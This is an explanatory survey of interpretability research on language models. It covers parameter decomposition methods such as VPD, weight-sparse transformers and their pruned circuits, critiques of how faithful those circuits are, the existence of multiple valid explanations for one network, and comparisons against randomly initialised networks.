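Even if neurons were readable, the weights between them would not necessarily be. The virtual weight between two neurons in different layers comes from multiplying the list of numbers that the earlier one writes to the stream by the list that the later one reads with. Two clear neurons might be linked only because the stream has too few dimensions to keep everything separate. "IN" and "utions" have such a link, although both are ordinary tokens whose meanings are clear. That model had 16 input tokens for every dimension of its stream. By Elhage and colleagues' count, deep transformers are even more crowded. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a deployed model, Anthropic researchers had already seen many virtual weights between features that were never active together over millions of tokens.

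Shone and Dunlap found that what a neuron adds to the stream keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers, so a reader following neurons across layers need not learn a new code for each layer. But this only shows what is available in the stream, and a later neuron may still have a large weight on something that makes no difference to its behaviour.

Arora and colleagues avoid most of this problem by measuring influence on particular inputs, where a link between neurons that are never active together cannot appear. But their circuit for verbs explains only the sentences they tested, while a set of readable weights would also cover new sentences. A more direct test would be to measure how many of the links between neurons in a model such as Qwen3-32B are effective. Turner and colleagues warn that their measures do not scale well to frontier models, except for links that feed the output scores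 directly, so that test would first need a substitute that takes less computation.

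## Splitting a small language model's weights into parts

Turner and colleagues were left with about 50 million useful links in a tiny model, and blamed this large number on the units the links connected. Researchers use parameter decomposition to look for better units inside the weight matrices. A training procedure splits each matrix into parts, and the researchers then try to work out what each part does. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues did this for every attention and MLP matrix of a small language model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), builds on two earlier methods that researchers tried mostly on toy networks. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). The second, from *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*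 (2025), is called SPD; it takes less compute than APD and is more robust.

### Pieces that read and write

Each part, or piece, is a rank-one matrix, which consists of two lists of numbers: a read direction V and a write direction U. The piece multiplies its input by V entry by entry and adds up the products to get a single number. It then multiplies U by that number and adds the result to the matrix's output. With V = (1, −1) and U = (2, 1), the input (5, 3) gives a reading of 2, so the piece writes (4, 2). The input (3, 3) gives a reading of 0, so the piece does nothing. The whole matrix is a sum of pieces,

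W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … ,

where UVᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of U times the j-th number of V.

Any matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways. For example, the two-by-two matrix that copies its input unchanged can be split into one piece that copies the first number and another that copies the second. It can also be split into a piece that reads and writes along the diagonal (1, 1) and a piece that does the same along (1, −1). If the matrix only receives inputs along those diagonals, the second split needs just one piece for each input, while the first always needs both. Choosing between the splits therefore requires knowing the inputs as well as the weights.

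VPD narrows the choice with four requirements. The pieces must add up to the original weights. Few of them should matter for any one input. It must be possible to remove the others in any combination without changing the output. Each piece should be as simple as possible. A matrix may have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A leftover matrix makes up any difference between the pieces and the original weights, and training pushes it towards zero.

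### Deciding which pieces matter

A second neural network, the causal importance function, takes the model's activations as input and gives every piece a number g between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. A value of 0 means that removing the piece there, partly or wholly, should not change the output, while a value of 1 means that the piece has to stay. Training pushes these numbers down, so that few pieces count as important. This second network has about 540 million weights, based on the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues give, which is eight times as many as the model they studied. Nobody has explained how that network works either, so its values of g can be trusted only as far as the removal tests used to train and check them.

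Each test multiplies every piece by a mask m, a number somewhere between g and 1. An important piece keeps its full strength, while an unimportant one can have any strength from nothing to full. The leftover matrix always has an importance of 0. The masked reconstruction loss is

loss = average over texts x of D( f(x | W), f(x | W′) ), with W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + … ,

where f gives the model's predictions and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original predictions and those of the masked model. Bushnaq and colleagues want this loss to be small for every permitted set of masks, which is much stricter than asking that all the unimportant pieces can go at once.

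The difference matters when two pieces cancel each other. In the sentence about Maria, the scores were 3 for "umbrella", 2 for "coat" and 0 for "keys". Suppose that piece A adds 3 to the score of "coat" and piece B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing and gives a loss of 0, so a test that only removes them together would classify both as unimportant. Removing only B raises the score of "coat" to 5 and its probability from 26 to 88 per cent, with a loss of about 1 nat. VPD therefore has to count both as important. Without that rule, someone could conclude from the explanation that B plays no part in the prediction, edit B for some other purpose, and unintentionally change the prediction to "coat".

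Thousands of pieces have too many combinations of masks to test them all, so VPD samples them in two ways. Random masks take any permitted strength with equal probability. In the example, they would typically shift the score of "coat" by about 1. A search finds adversarial masks by adjusting the strengths step by step to make the loss as large as possible. In the example, it would move directly toward the full shift of 3. SPD used only random masks. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a decomposition trained this way can look good on average even though some permitted masks make its predictions worse than random guessing.

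The pieces are simple partly because each is rank-one. But the researchers saw signs that some pieces were doing two unrelated jobs, one when the reading was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative, much like the neuron poles that Cammarata counts separately. They added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the share of positions where a piece matters, so one piece that matters at half the positions is penalized more than two that each matter at a quarter of them.

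### What the decomposed model can do

The model has four layers and 67 million weights. Bushnaq and colleagues split 24 matrices, which contain 28 million of those weights, but not the embedding and unembedding tables. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were still in use after training. On average, 205 of those have an importance above zero at any one position.

The table gives the loss on held-out text when the pieces run without the leftover matrix. The last column, "pretraining compute recovered", gives the share of its original training that the model needed to reach the same loss.

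| How the pieces run | Loss in nats | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

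Running only the 205 or so important pieces raises the model's loss by 0.23 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about a fifth. The gap looks far worse when expressed as training compute, because most of a model's improvement comes early in training. The compute figure is still a useful warning, since what the short description leaves out improves the model's predictions about as much as the last 88 per cent of its training did.

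The results under adversarial masks are less reassuring. The divergence from the original model is 0.83 nats after 20 steps of search, a little less than in the coat example, but it rises to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8, so the longer searches find masks that make the model confidently wrong. These masks weaken only what the importance function had marked as expendable.

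Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but argue that demanding complete robustness would be a mistake. For example, if 1,000 unused pieces each move a score by 0.01, half up and half down, random masks typically shift the total by about 0.1, but a search that removes exactly the 500 downward pieces shifts it by 5. Few people would say that the prediction depends on those pieces, which only contribute interference of the kind Turner and colleagues measured. To limit how precisely the search can select such pieces, the evaluation requires it to use the same masks for every text in a batch. How much robustness is enough remains open, and the researchers suggest judging it by the removals that people are likely to perform in practice.

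Encouragingly, the method leaves spare capacity unused. When the number of available pieces ranged from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different counting method. By contrast, transcoders trained on the same model kept using nearly all the features they were given, splitting broad ones into narrower ones. The pieces themselves vary more between runs than their number does. When the researchers repeated the full decomposition from a different random start and paired each piece with its closest match in the other run, the average cosine similarity was only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions. Some of this variation is harmless, because a mechanism that needs several pieces, like the copying matrix, can be divided among them in more than one way.

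A single piece can also span several attention heads. Like many language models, this one has a head that mostly attends to the previous token, but several other heads partly do the same. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece, each spread over several heads and important on more than 96 per cent of tokens. Removing that query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query piece had little effect.

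### Closing an angle bracket

After the text "< u , v", the model's top prediction is ">", with a probability of 54.7 per cent. To make this prediction, the model has to carry information about the opening bracket forward to "v". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces responsible by optimising the importances again for this one prediction, under two different tests.

The looser test removes everything outside the chosen set at once and requires only that ">" stays likely. A set of 14 pieces passes, including a route from the opening bracket through attention in layer 2 to two MLP pieces, in layers 2 and 3, that raise the score of ">". In the stricter test, random and adversarial masks can bring the excluded pieces back at any strength. The 14 pieces fail completely under adversarial masks, and the set grows to 158 pieces under this test.

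The looser test can miss the role of attention in layer 1. When the researchers removed that layer's attention output pieces at "v" from the original model, the probability of ">" fell from 54.7 to 1.5 per cent. When they removed the same pieces from the 158-piece set, with everything outside the set switched off, the probability stayed at almost 100 per cent. From the second experiment alone, one would conclude that layer 1's attention has nothing to do with closing the bracket.

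The same thing happened with "The princess lost". The model continues it with "her" at a probability of 58.6 per cent. Six pieces are enough under the looser test, but they raise the probability to 89.5 per cent, so they don't fully explain the model's prediction. They favour "her" but omit whatever favours other words, and adversarial masks push the probability below 0.05 per cent. The stricter set has 150 pieces and is still incomplete, since adversarial masks lower the probability to 44.3 per cent even with all 150 in place.

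How much of the network an explanation of one prediction has to cite depends on what the person wants to know. Someone who asks why the model chose ">" over ")" can learn a good deal from the two MLP pieces. Without them, the probability of ">" drops to 4.6 per cent and much of the lost probability goes to other closing marks, so the rest of the network evidently still detects that something is open. The 14 pieces are sufficient for the prediction, but only the longer list comes close to covering everything an engineer would have to leave alone to keep the prediction as it is.

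These counts depend on how each run was set up. The penalty on the number of pieces was twice as heavy in the run that found 14 as in the run that found 158, and the stricter run used only four steps of adversarial search. A lighter penalty or a longer search would probably have kept more pieces. The gap is still too large to dismiss, and the looser kind of test is common. Arora and colleagues, for example, used a version of it for their circuit of about 200 neurons. In a post announcing the paper, also titled *Interpreting language model parameters*, the researchers write that their results cast some doubt on most of the subnetworks others have published.

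### Lookup tables and the length of a description

Bushnaq and colleagues defend the strict test with a deliberately absurd decomposition. It has one component for each text in the training data, chosen so that the network gives the right output when that component runs alone. One last component makes everything sum to the original weights and is declared never important. Every text then needs only one component, and removing all the others at once does no harm. But this decomposition is just a lookup table with no entries for new texts, and it can be built from the model's outputs without knowing how the model computes them.

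The any-combination rule excludes the table because switching on even a few of the other components would ruin the output. The rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components accounts for the model's output on one text and another set for its output on a second text, the two sets together should still work on both. In principle, researchers could build from explanations of single predictions to a general account of bracket closing, and then of larger parts of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough for this.

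The lookup table also shows why counting the components used is a poor measure of an explanation's length. It uses one component per text, but it has as many components as texts. Minimum description length includes the length of both the list of components used and the components themselves. A piece of one of this model's attention matrices consists of 1,536 numbers, and a piece of an MLP matrix consists of 3,840. The 205 pieces active at a typical position therefore contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, at most 3 per cent of the 28 million weights they came from. All 9,972 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million. Decomposition makes the explanation of a single step much shorter, but the explanation of the whole model is about as long as the weights.

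Raising the importance threshold from 0 to 0.5 shortens the list of pieces but makes it less accurate, adding another 0.08 nats of loss. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a future version could rank the pieces by how much each one improves accuracy, so that a reader could choose between a short, rough account and a long, exact one.

Even then, the length of the list would be a stand-in for the length of a description of the computation, which is what the researchers want to shorten. One piece could interact with the network's nonlinear functions in a much more complicated way than another piece of the same size. The researchers have no general measure of how simple a piece is and call finding one an open problem. The method would also struggle to separate circuits that are always active together, as one of the researchers acknowledges in the discussion under the announcement.

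The diagrams of the bracket and princess predictions are attribution graphs, which show how strongly each piece influenced later pieces on one input. They can't be used to compute the model's output, because an arrow gives the size of an influence but not the function that produced it. The size can also be wrong, because the method estimates it from the effect of a very small change. If a head already gives 99.9 per cent of its attention to one position, a small change in the score does almost nothing, so the arrow is faint even though removing the piece behind it might shift the attention to another position.

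### Editing one piece by hand

If a piece does only one job, changing it should change only one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece in layer 2 that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but has little or no activity on other colons. They kept its read direction and changed its write direction to point towards the output token "o". The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

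The researchers compared the hand edit with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on ten examples did less damage than the hand edit to the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon, but more to text in general. With 947 examples, it did less damage than the hand edit on both measures, even though the researchers had picked the task because it suited their method. However, they had used the emoticon piece to find LoRA's training examples, and the hand edit was the first technique they tried.

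A later experiment on the same model, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, did better with an even smaller change. A Goodfire researcher wanted to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving English, and trained only the strength of existing pieces. The first attempt used 16 pieces and often ruined French, Spanish and Italian as well. This was because most of the pieces had automatically written labels that mentioned foreign languages in general. Rescaling the only piece whose label mentioned German alone brought German down to chance with about four German tokens of training data, whereas LoRA needed 32 to do the same with equally little damage to English. Rescaling the single piece also left French and Spanish almost unchanged.

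The edit still hurt the model's performance on Italian, and the texts that activate the piece indicated that its label was wrong, or at least too narrow. The edit had therefore served as a test of the explanation. The researcher admits that the data comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the decomposition had already used plenty of German text.

### Decomposing only part of a model

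Splitting a whole model takes a lot of computation, and much of it goes to behaviour that a particular investigation doesn't need. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only what a model uses on chosen inputs. A small set of pieces must reproduce the model's predictions on those inputs, and a catch-all matrix holds the rest of the weights. An adversarial search can remove the catch-all on the chosen inputs, but it always stays in place on ordinary text. When training left out ordinary text, the pieces still reproduced the chosen predictions, but removing them caused heavy damage on other inputs.

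The method was also applied to the four-layer model on CSS, the language that describes the appearance of web pages. It found 1,638 pieces, using about 7 per cent of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made only of those pieces stays fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6 nats. On other programming languages and on English, the divergence is 2 nats or more, and on English the reduced model mostly repeats "the". Some pieces are very specific. One is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python.

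Vigouroux and Sharkey also tried a 12-layer model, with 85 million weights outside its embeddings. The model correctly completes "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", two lines that Python programmers habitually write. The decomposition found 248 pieces for the two lines. Removing the pieces specific to one line erased that line's completion and hardly affected other text. The researchers then swapped the write directions within two pairs of pieces, adjusting their strength, and the model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np". This is stronger evidence than the removals, because nothing in the training had prepared the pieces for such a swap. However, the case is an easy one, since the model had memorised two short phrases.

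Narrowing the input text changes which pieces the method finds. For the same two lines of Python, the targeted method found 77 pieces in the four-layer model, while the full decomposition uses 1,708. Two pieces that always act together on the chosen text can merge into one, and only other text would show that they are separate. The choice of text therefore affects the length of an explanation at least as much as the choice of test did for the angle bracket.

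Redundancy is a problem for both full and targeted decomposition. If two mechanisms do the same job and either is enough, the pressure to use few pieces favours leaving one out. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model that copies a number independently in two layers, and their method missed many of the relevant pieces. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition. Someone who relied on the pieces found this way to erase a dangerous fact might leave a working copy in the model.

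### Larger models

In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues announced that the approach was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". VPD did poorly in the first outside test on much larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, and asked an AI judge to spot which of five text examples did not belong to a piece. The judge scored 37 per cent on VPD's pieces from GPT-2 but only 20 and 22 per cent on those from the two larger models, where guessing would score 20 per cent.

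Their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition, scored 68, 62 and 57 per cent. It ties each piece to a feature in the model's activations, so the piece runs only when the feature is active. It also trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they came from, which is a more direct signal than the model's final predictions many layers later. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the pieces linked to a chosen feature affected that feature, relative to others, 6.7 times as much as removing random pieces. The figure for VPD was 0.9, slightly worse than random. Cao and colleagues also scaled the method to GPT-2 small, splitting all 72 of its attention and MLP matrices into a total of 442,368 pieces.

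These comparisons come from the developers of the rival method, and VPD has many settings that need tuning for each model. The rival method is also less constrained, because Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that the pieces sum to the original weights and stopped training the pieces to withstand removal in arbitrary combinations. They had found that these objectives had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. Their pieces are easier to recognise and edit, but have not been put through the test that rules out a lookup table.

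## Models trained with almost all weights at zero

The methods described so far try to interpret models that have already been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained models at OpenAI with few connections, to make them easier to interpret. In the sparsest of these models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

A zero weight is easy to read, because it connects nothing. Zeros also help avoid the interference weights that Turner and colleagues found in their one-layer model, because engineers can make the residual stream much wider without increasing the number of nonzero weights. One of the OpenAI researchers argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that training with sparse weights is a very straightforward way to be sure a model has no interference weights.

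### Keeping only the largest weights

After each ordinary training update, the procedure keeps the entries that are largest in magnitude in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps every entry at the start of training, then gradually lowers the share it keeps over the first half. Training still updates the zeroed weights, so one can become nonzero again if it grows large enough to displace another. The procedure also mildly limits activations, allowing about one in four to be nonzero.

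The zero weights also give the residual stream natural axes, which it lacks in ordinary transformers, because almost any rotation of the stream would make those weights nonzero. The individual numbers in the stream, called channels, are therefore reasonable units to study.

The model has one dense part, a table with an entry for each pair of tokens in the 2,048-token vocabulary (about 4.2 million numbers). The table adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current one, so the sparse weights do not need to encode which tokens often follow which. It is also easy to interpret.

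### Finding small circuits

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one task, it has to follow a variable with ".add" if the variable holds a set and "+=" if it holds a string. In a different task, it has to predict "in" for one kind of loop and a colon for another.

For each task, the researchers pruned the model down to the smallest circuit they could find. The nodes of a circuit are neurons, channels within attention heads, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a channel of the residual stream. The edges are the nonzero weights between them. Pruning gives every node an on-off switch and adjusts all the switches together to keep both the task loss and the number of nodes left on low. A node that is off is held at its average activation over the training text. The usual target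 was a loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 per cent for the correct token.

On average across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicts Python equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient. Making a model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved its predictions and shrank its circuits. Setting more weights to zero at a fixed width also shrank the circuits but made the predictions worse.

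The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Python allows either single or double quotation marks around a string, as long as the two ends match. In the first MLP layer, a "quote detector" neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark, while a "quote type classifier" neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the detector for its keys and the classifier for its values. Its query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark, wherever that is, and copies the classifier's value to the last token. A positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value a single one.

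The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could have traced this circuit from the weights alone, without examples of the task. However, some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in the training text.

### Counting brackets by averaging

Another task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit starts with the embedding of an opening bracket, which writes to three channels of the stream. An attention head combines these into a single value that is high at every opening bracket. The head attends almost equally to all tokens, so its output is the average of that value over the whole text, and the circuit uses this average as its measure of nesting depth. A second head compares the depth with a threshold and makes "]]" more likely when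 the depth is above it.

This way of counting can fail on long lists because the average falls as the list grows. Suppose the value is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 everywhere else. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.1, which is below the threshold, so the model should mistakenly close the list with a single bracket.

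Gao and colleagues found that the unpruned model does fail on long nested lists, and that the failures follow the decline in the channel that carries the average. The researchers also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, which led the model to predict "]]".

These results are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because they come from the whole model on inputs that weren't used in the pruning. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, but this doesn't show that they count in the same way, since other mechanisms could also fail as lists get longer.

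The diagram of this circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the researchers simplified it by hand. They removed a later attention layer that largely repeated the count, and rescaled other nodes to compensate. The six channels they describe have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. They interpreted three circuits this way, which they chose for looking simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

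### Describing weights one at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may have other roles in other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether one short description of a single weight can hold across all the text a model was trained on.

Researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function that returns true or false for every position in the text. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the best function returns true when the current token is "import" or "from".

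To score a description, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim remove the weight everywhere and put it back only where the function is true. The share of the damage that this repairs is

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_∅ − L₀),

where L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L_∅ is the loss without the weight, and L_f is the loss with the weight restored only at the described positions. They then do the reverse and restore the weight only where the function is false. A description passes if the first repair recovers at least 75 per cent of the damage and the reverse at most 25 per cent. It may apply to no more than half of all positions. A function that chose positions at random would therefore recover about half the damage at best. The function for "import" and "from" recovers 100 per cent, and its reverse recovers nothing.

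The researchers applied this to samples of nonzero MLP weights from four models. Drori (2026) trained two of them, one sparse and one dense, on simple short stories for *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. The fourth, Pythia-70m, is an ordinary dense model. All the percentages below are for text not used to write the descriptions. The last column counts a weight only if its average score over ten samples of text passes and is reliably above chance.

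| Model | Passes on one new sample | Passes reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim summarise the result for sparse models as 12 to 31 per cent, which matches neither column. An earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gave 17 to 35 per cent for the sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for the dense ones, consistent with the single-sample figures. The stricter test roughly halves the figures for the sparse models and reduces those for the dense models to nearly zero. The evidence that sparse weights are easier to describe is therefore stronger, although fewer of them have a reliable description.

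The rates also depend on what the descriptions can express. One weight in the string-closing circuit matters only inside an open string, which can't be determined from the current token alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, functions limited to that token scored at best −0.98 for this weight, while a function that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83. Most of the functions are lookups of one token, and none can express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". Using a different language model to write the functions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

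Even a description with a perfect score leaves much of a weight's role unexplained, because it covers when the weight matters but not what effect the weight has. Such descriptions can still reveal details that a label for the whole neuron would hide. In Gao and colleagues' model, one neuron responds to numbers in general, but several of its nine incoming weights have narrower descriptions, such as one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers.

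### The price of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Better software could narrow the gap, but the researchers think sparse models can never match the efficiency of dense ones.

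They also haven't been able to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than 28,000 times that size. Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits which suggest that some behaviours of ordinary dense models have fairly small circuits too, although the neuron circuits don't explain attention.

Gao and colleagues hope to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. A researcher can then change a readable node in the sparse model and make the equivalent change in the dense one. They tried this on a four-layer dense model, using a sparse-model node for the type of quotation mark. The text had opened a string with a double mark, but the change made the dense model much more likely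 to close it with a single one. A similar change to a node that helps predict colons had a weaker effect.

These are two selected examples from a small model. The researchers suggest two ways to go further. One is to build a series of readable models, up to the ability of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, and look for patterns that also occur in larger systems. The other is to build bridges only for a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

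### Does pruning find the circuit the model uses?

Drori repeated the pruning experiments with two-layer models on three language tasks. In one, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she". In another, it picks out the first of two people, as in "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". In the third, it chooses between a full stop and a question mark.

The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the question-mark task, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable, but when Drori compared them with the models they came from, they turned out to be misleading in several ways.

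One test used a nonsensical task in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, so the right answer to "when leo went to the woods" was "is". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05 nats, or a typical probability above 95 per cent for the "correct" word. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but a network with thousands of nodes evidently contains small subsets that do things the whole network never does.

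In the ordinary pronoun task, the original model has an attention head that attends from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no queries or keys for this head, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Someone studying the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name, although the original model does locate it.

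Nodes can also play a different role in a circuit than in the original model. One node in a question-mark circuit is negative for questions and close to zero for other sentences. In the original model, its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't distinguish questions from statements. An accurate description of the node's role in the circuit would therefore be wrong for the original model.

The clearest failure came from changing the inputs. In the task with two people, Drori pruned using only sentences in which one person was male and the other female. A circuit could solve these either by matching the pronoun to the first person or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The original model was right 89 per cent of the time on such sentences and 81 per cent when both people had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first person. Drori ran the pruning from 100 different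 random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. But many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong when both people had the same gender, because they used the rule based on the second person.

Normalisation may explain part of this. Suppose 100 nodes each add a little to the score of the right word. A circuit that keeps only five of them should have a much weaker signal. But removing nodes also shrinks the whole stream, and the final normalisation step scales it back up, which makes the five nodes look more powerful than they were. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They also did better on people of the same gender in the wider of two models tested, but worse in the narrower one.

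Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but does not conclude the same of sparse training. An important difference between the two studies is that Gao and colleagues hold removed nodes at their average activation, while Drori set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later wondered whether averages would have given more faithful circuits, even if that took around 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. One reply to Drori's post, apparently from a member of the OpenAI team, praises the examples of nodes changing their behaviour but reports that zeros had generally given larger circuits in "our experiments". Another reply recommends letting an adversary choose which removed nodes to restore, the approach Bushnaq and colleagues use for decomposed weights.

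Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits do not meet a stricter standard, causal scrubbing. Under that standard, a node outside the circuit should be replaceable by any value it takes on ordinary text, not just its average. They argued that using averages was unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because pushing a model into unusual states should usually harm its performance. Drori's nonsense task is a counterexample, at least when the removed nodes are set to zero, because the search selected the unusual states that improved performance.

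Drori's results mean that small size and a low loss are weak evidence that the circuits for quotation marks and brackets are correct. They don't show that these circuits are wrong, because Drori studied other models and tasks. The bracket circuit has better support, because researchers used it to correctly predict errors in the unpruned model. Drori's second-person circuits would have failed that kind of test.

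### Several correct explanations of one network

A better pruning method would not settle whether there is only one right circuit to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

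They first listed every circuit in this network and ran each on its own. Eighty-five computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, more than 45,000 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed in several ways. For example, a program could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. To test whether a group of neurons carries out a step of an algorithm, the researchers replaced its activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as it should under that algorithm. They tried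 only two algorithms, but 159 ways of matching one of them to parts of the network passed this test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network to compute more functions at once, up to about four, reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

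Some of these circuits may differ only by an unnecessary neuron, which would make the disagreement less serious than the totals suggest. But choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which an input X is either 0 or 1, two nodes, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If removed nodes are set to zero, A alone, B alone, and A and B together all give the right output for every input. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B and rules out the two together, which is the only answer that describes the whole network.

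Changing a node inside the network does settle it. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0, so that circuit is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. The changes to try are obvious in this example, but in a large network, where backup routes may operate only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which changes will distinguish the explanations.

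Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Either A or B is likewise enough to predict the small network's output, but anyone who wants to stop the network from copying X needs to know about both, because removing A alone changes nothing.

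### Comparing with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without allowing for chance matches, so some of them seemed to respond. The equivalent test for an interpretability method is to apply it to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Several methods, including sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits, have produced plausible findings in such networks.

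*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making this comparison routine. Researchers run the same analysis on the trained network and on B copies with random weights, then calculate

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1),

where k is the number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network. If none of 20 copies does, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

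One experiment applied this test to BERT, an older language model, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative. They did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random copies of the model at any layer. Random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a probe can still learn which words tend to appear in negative reviews. A probe's success therefore shows that the information is present, but the model may not have worked out the sentiment.

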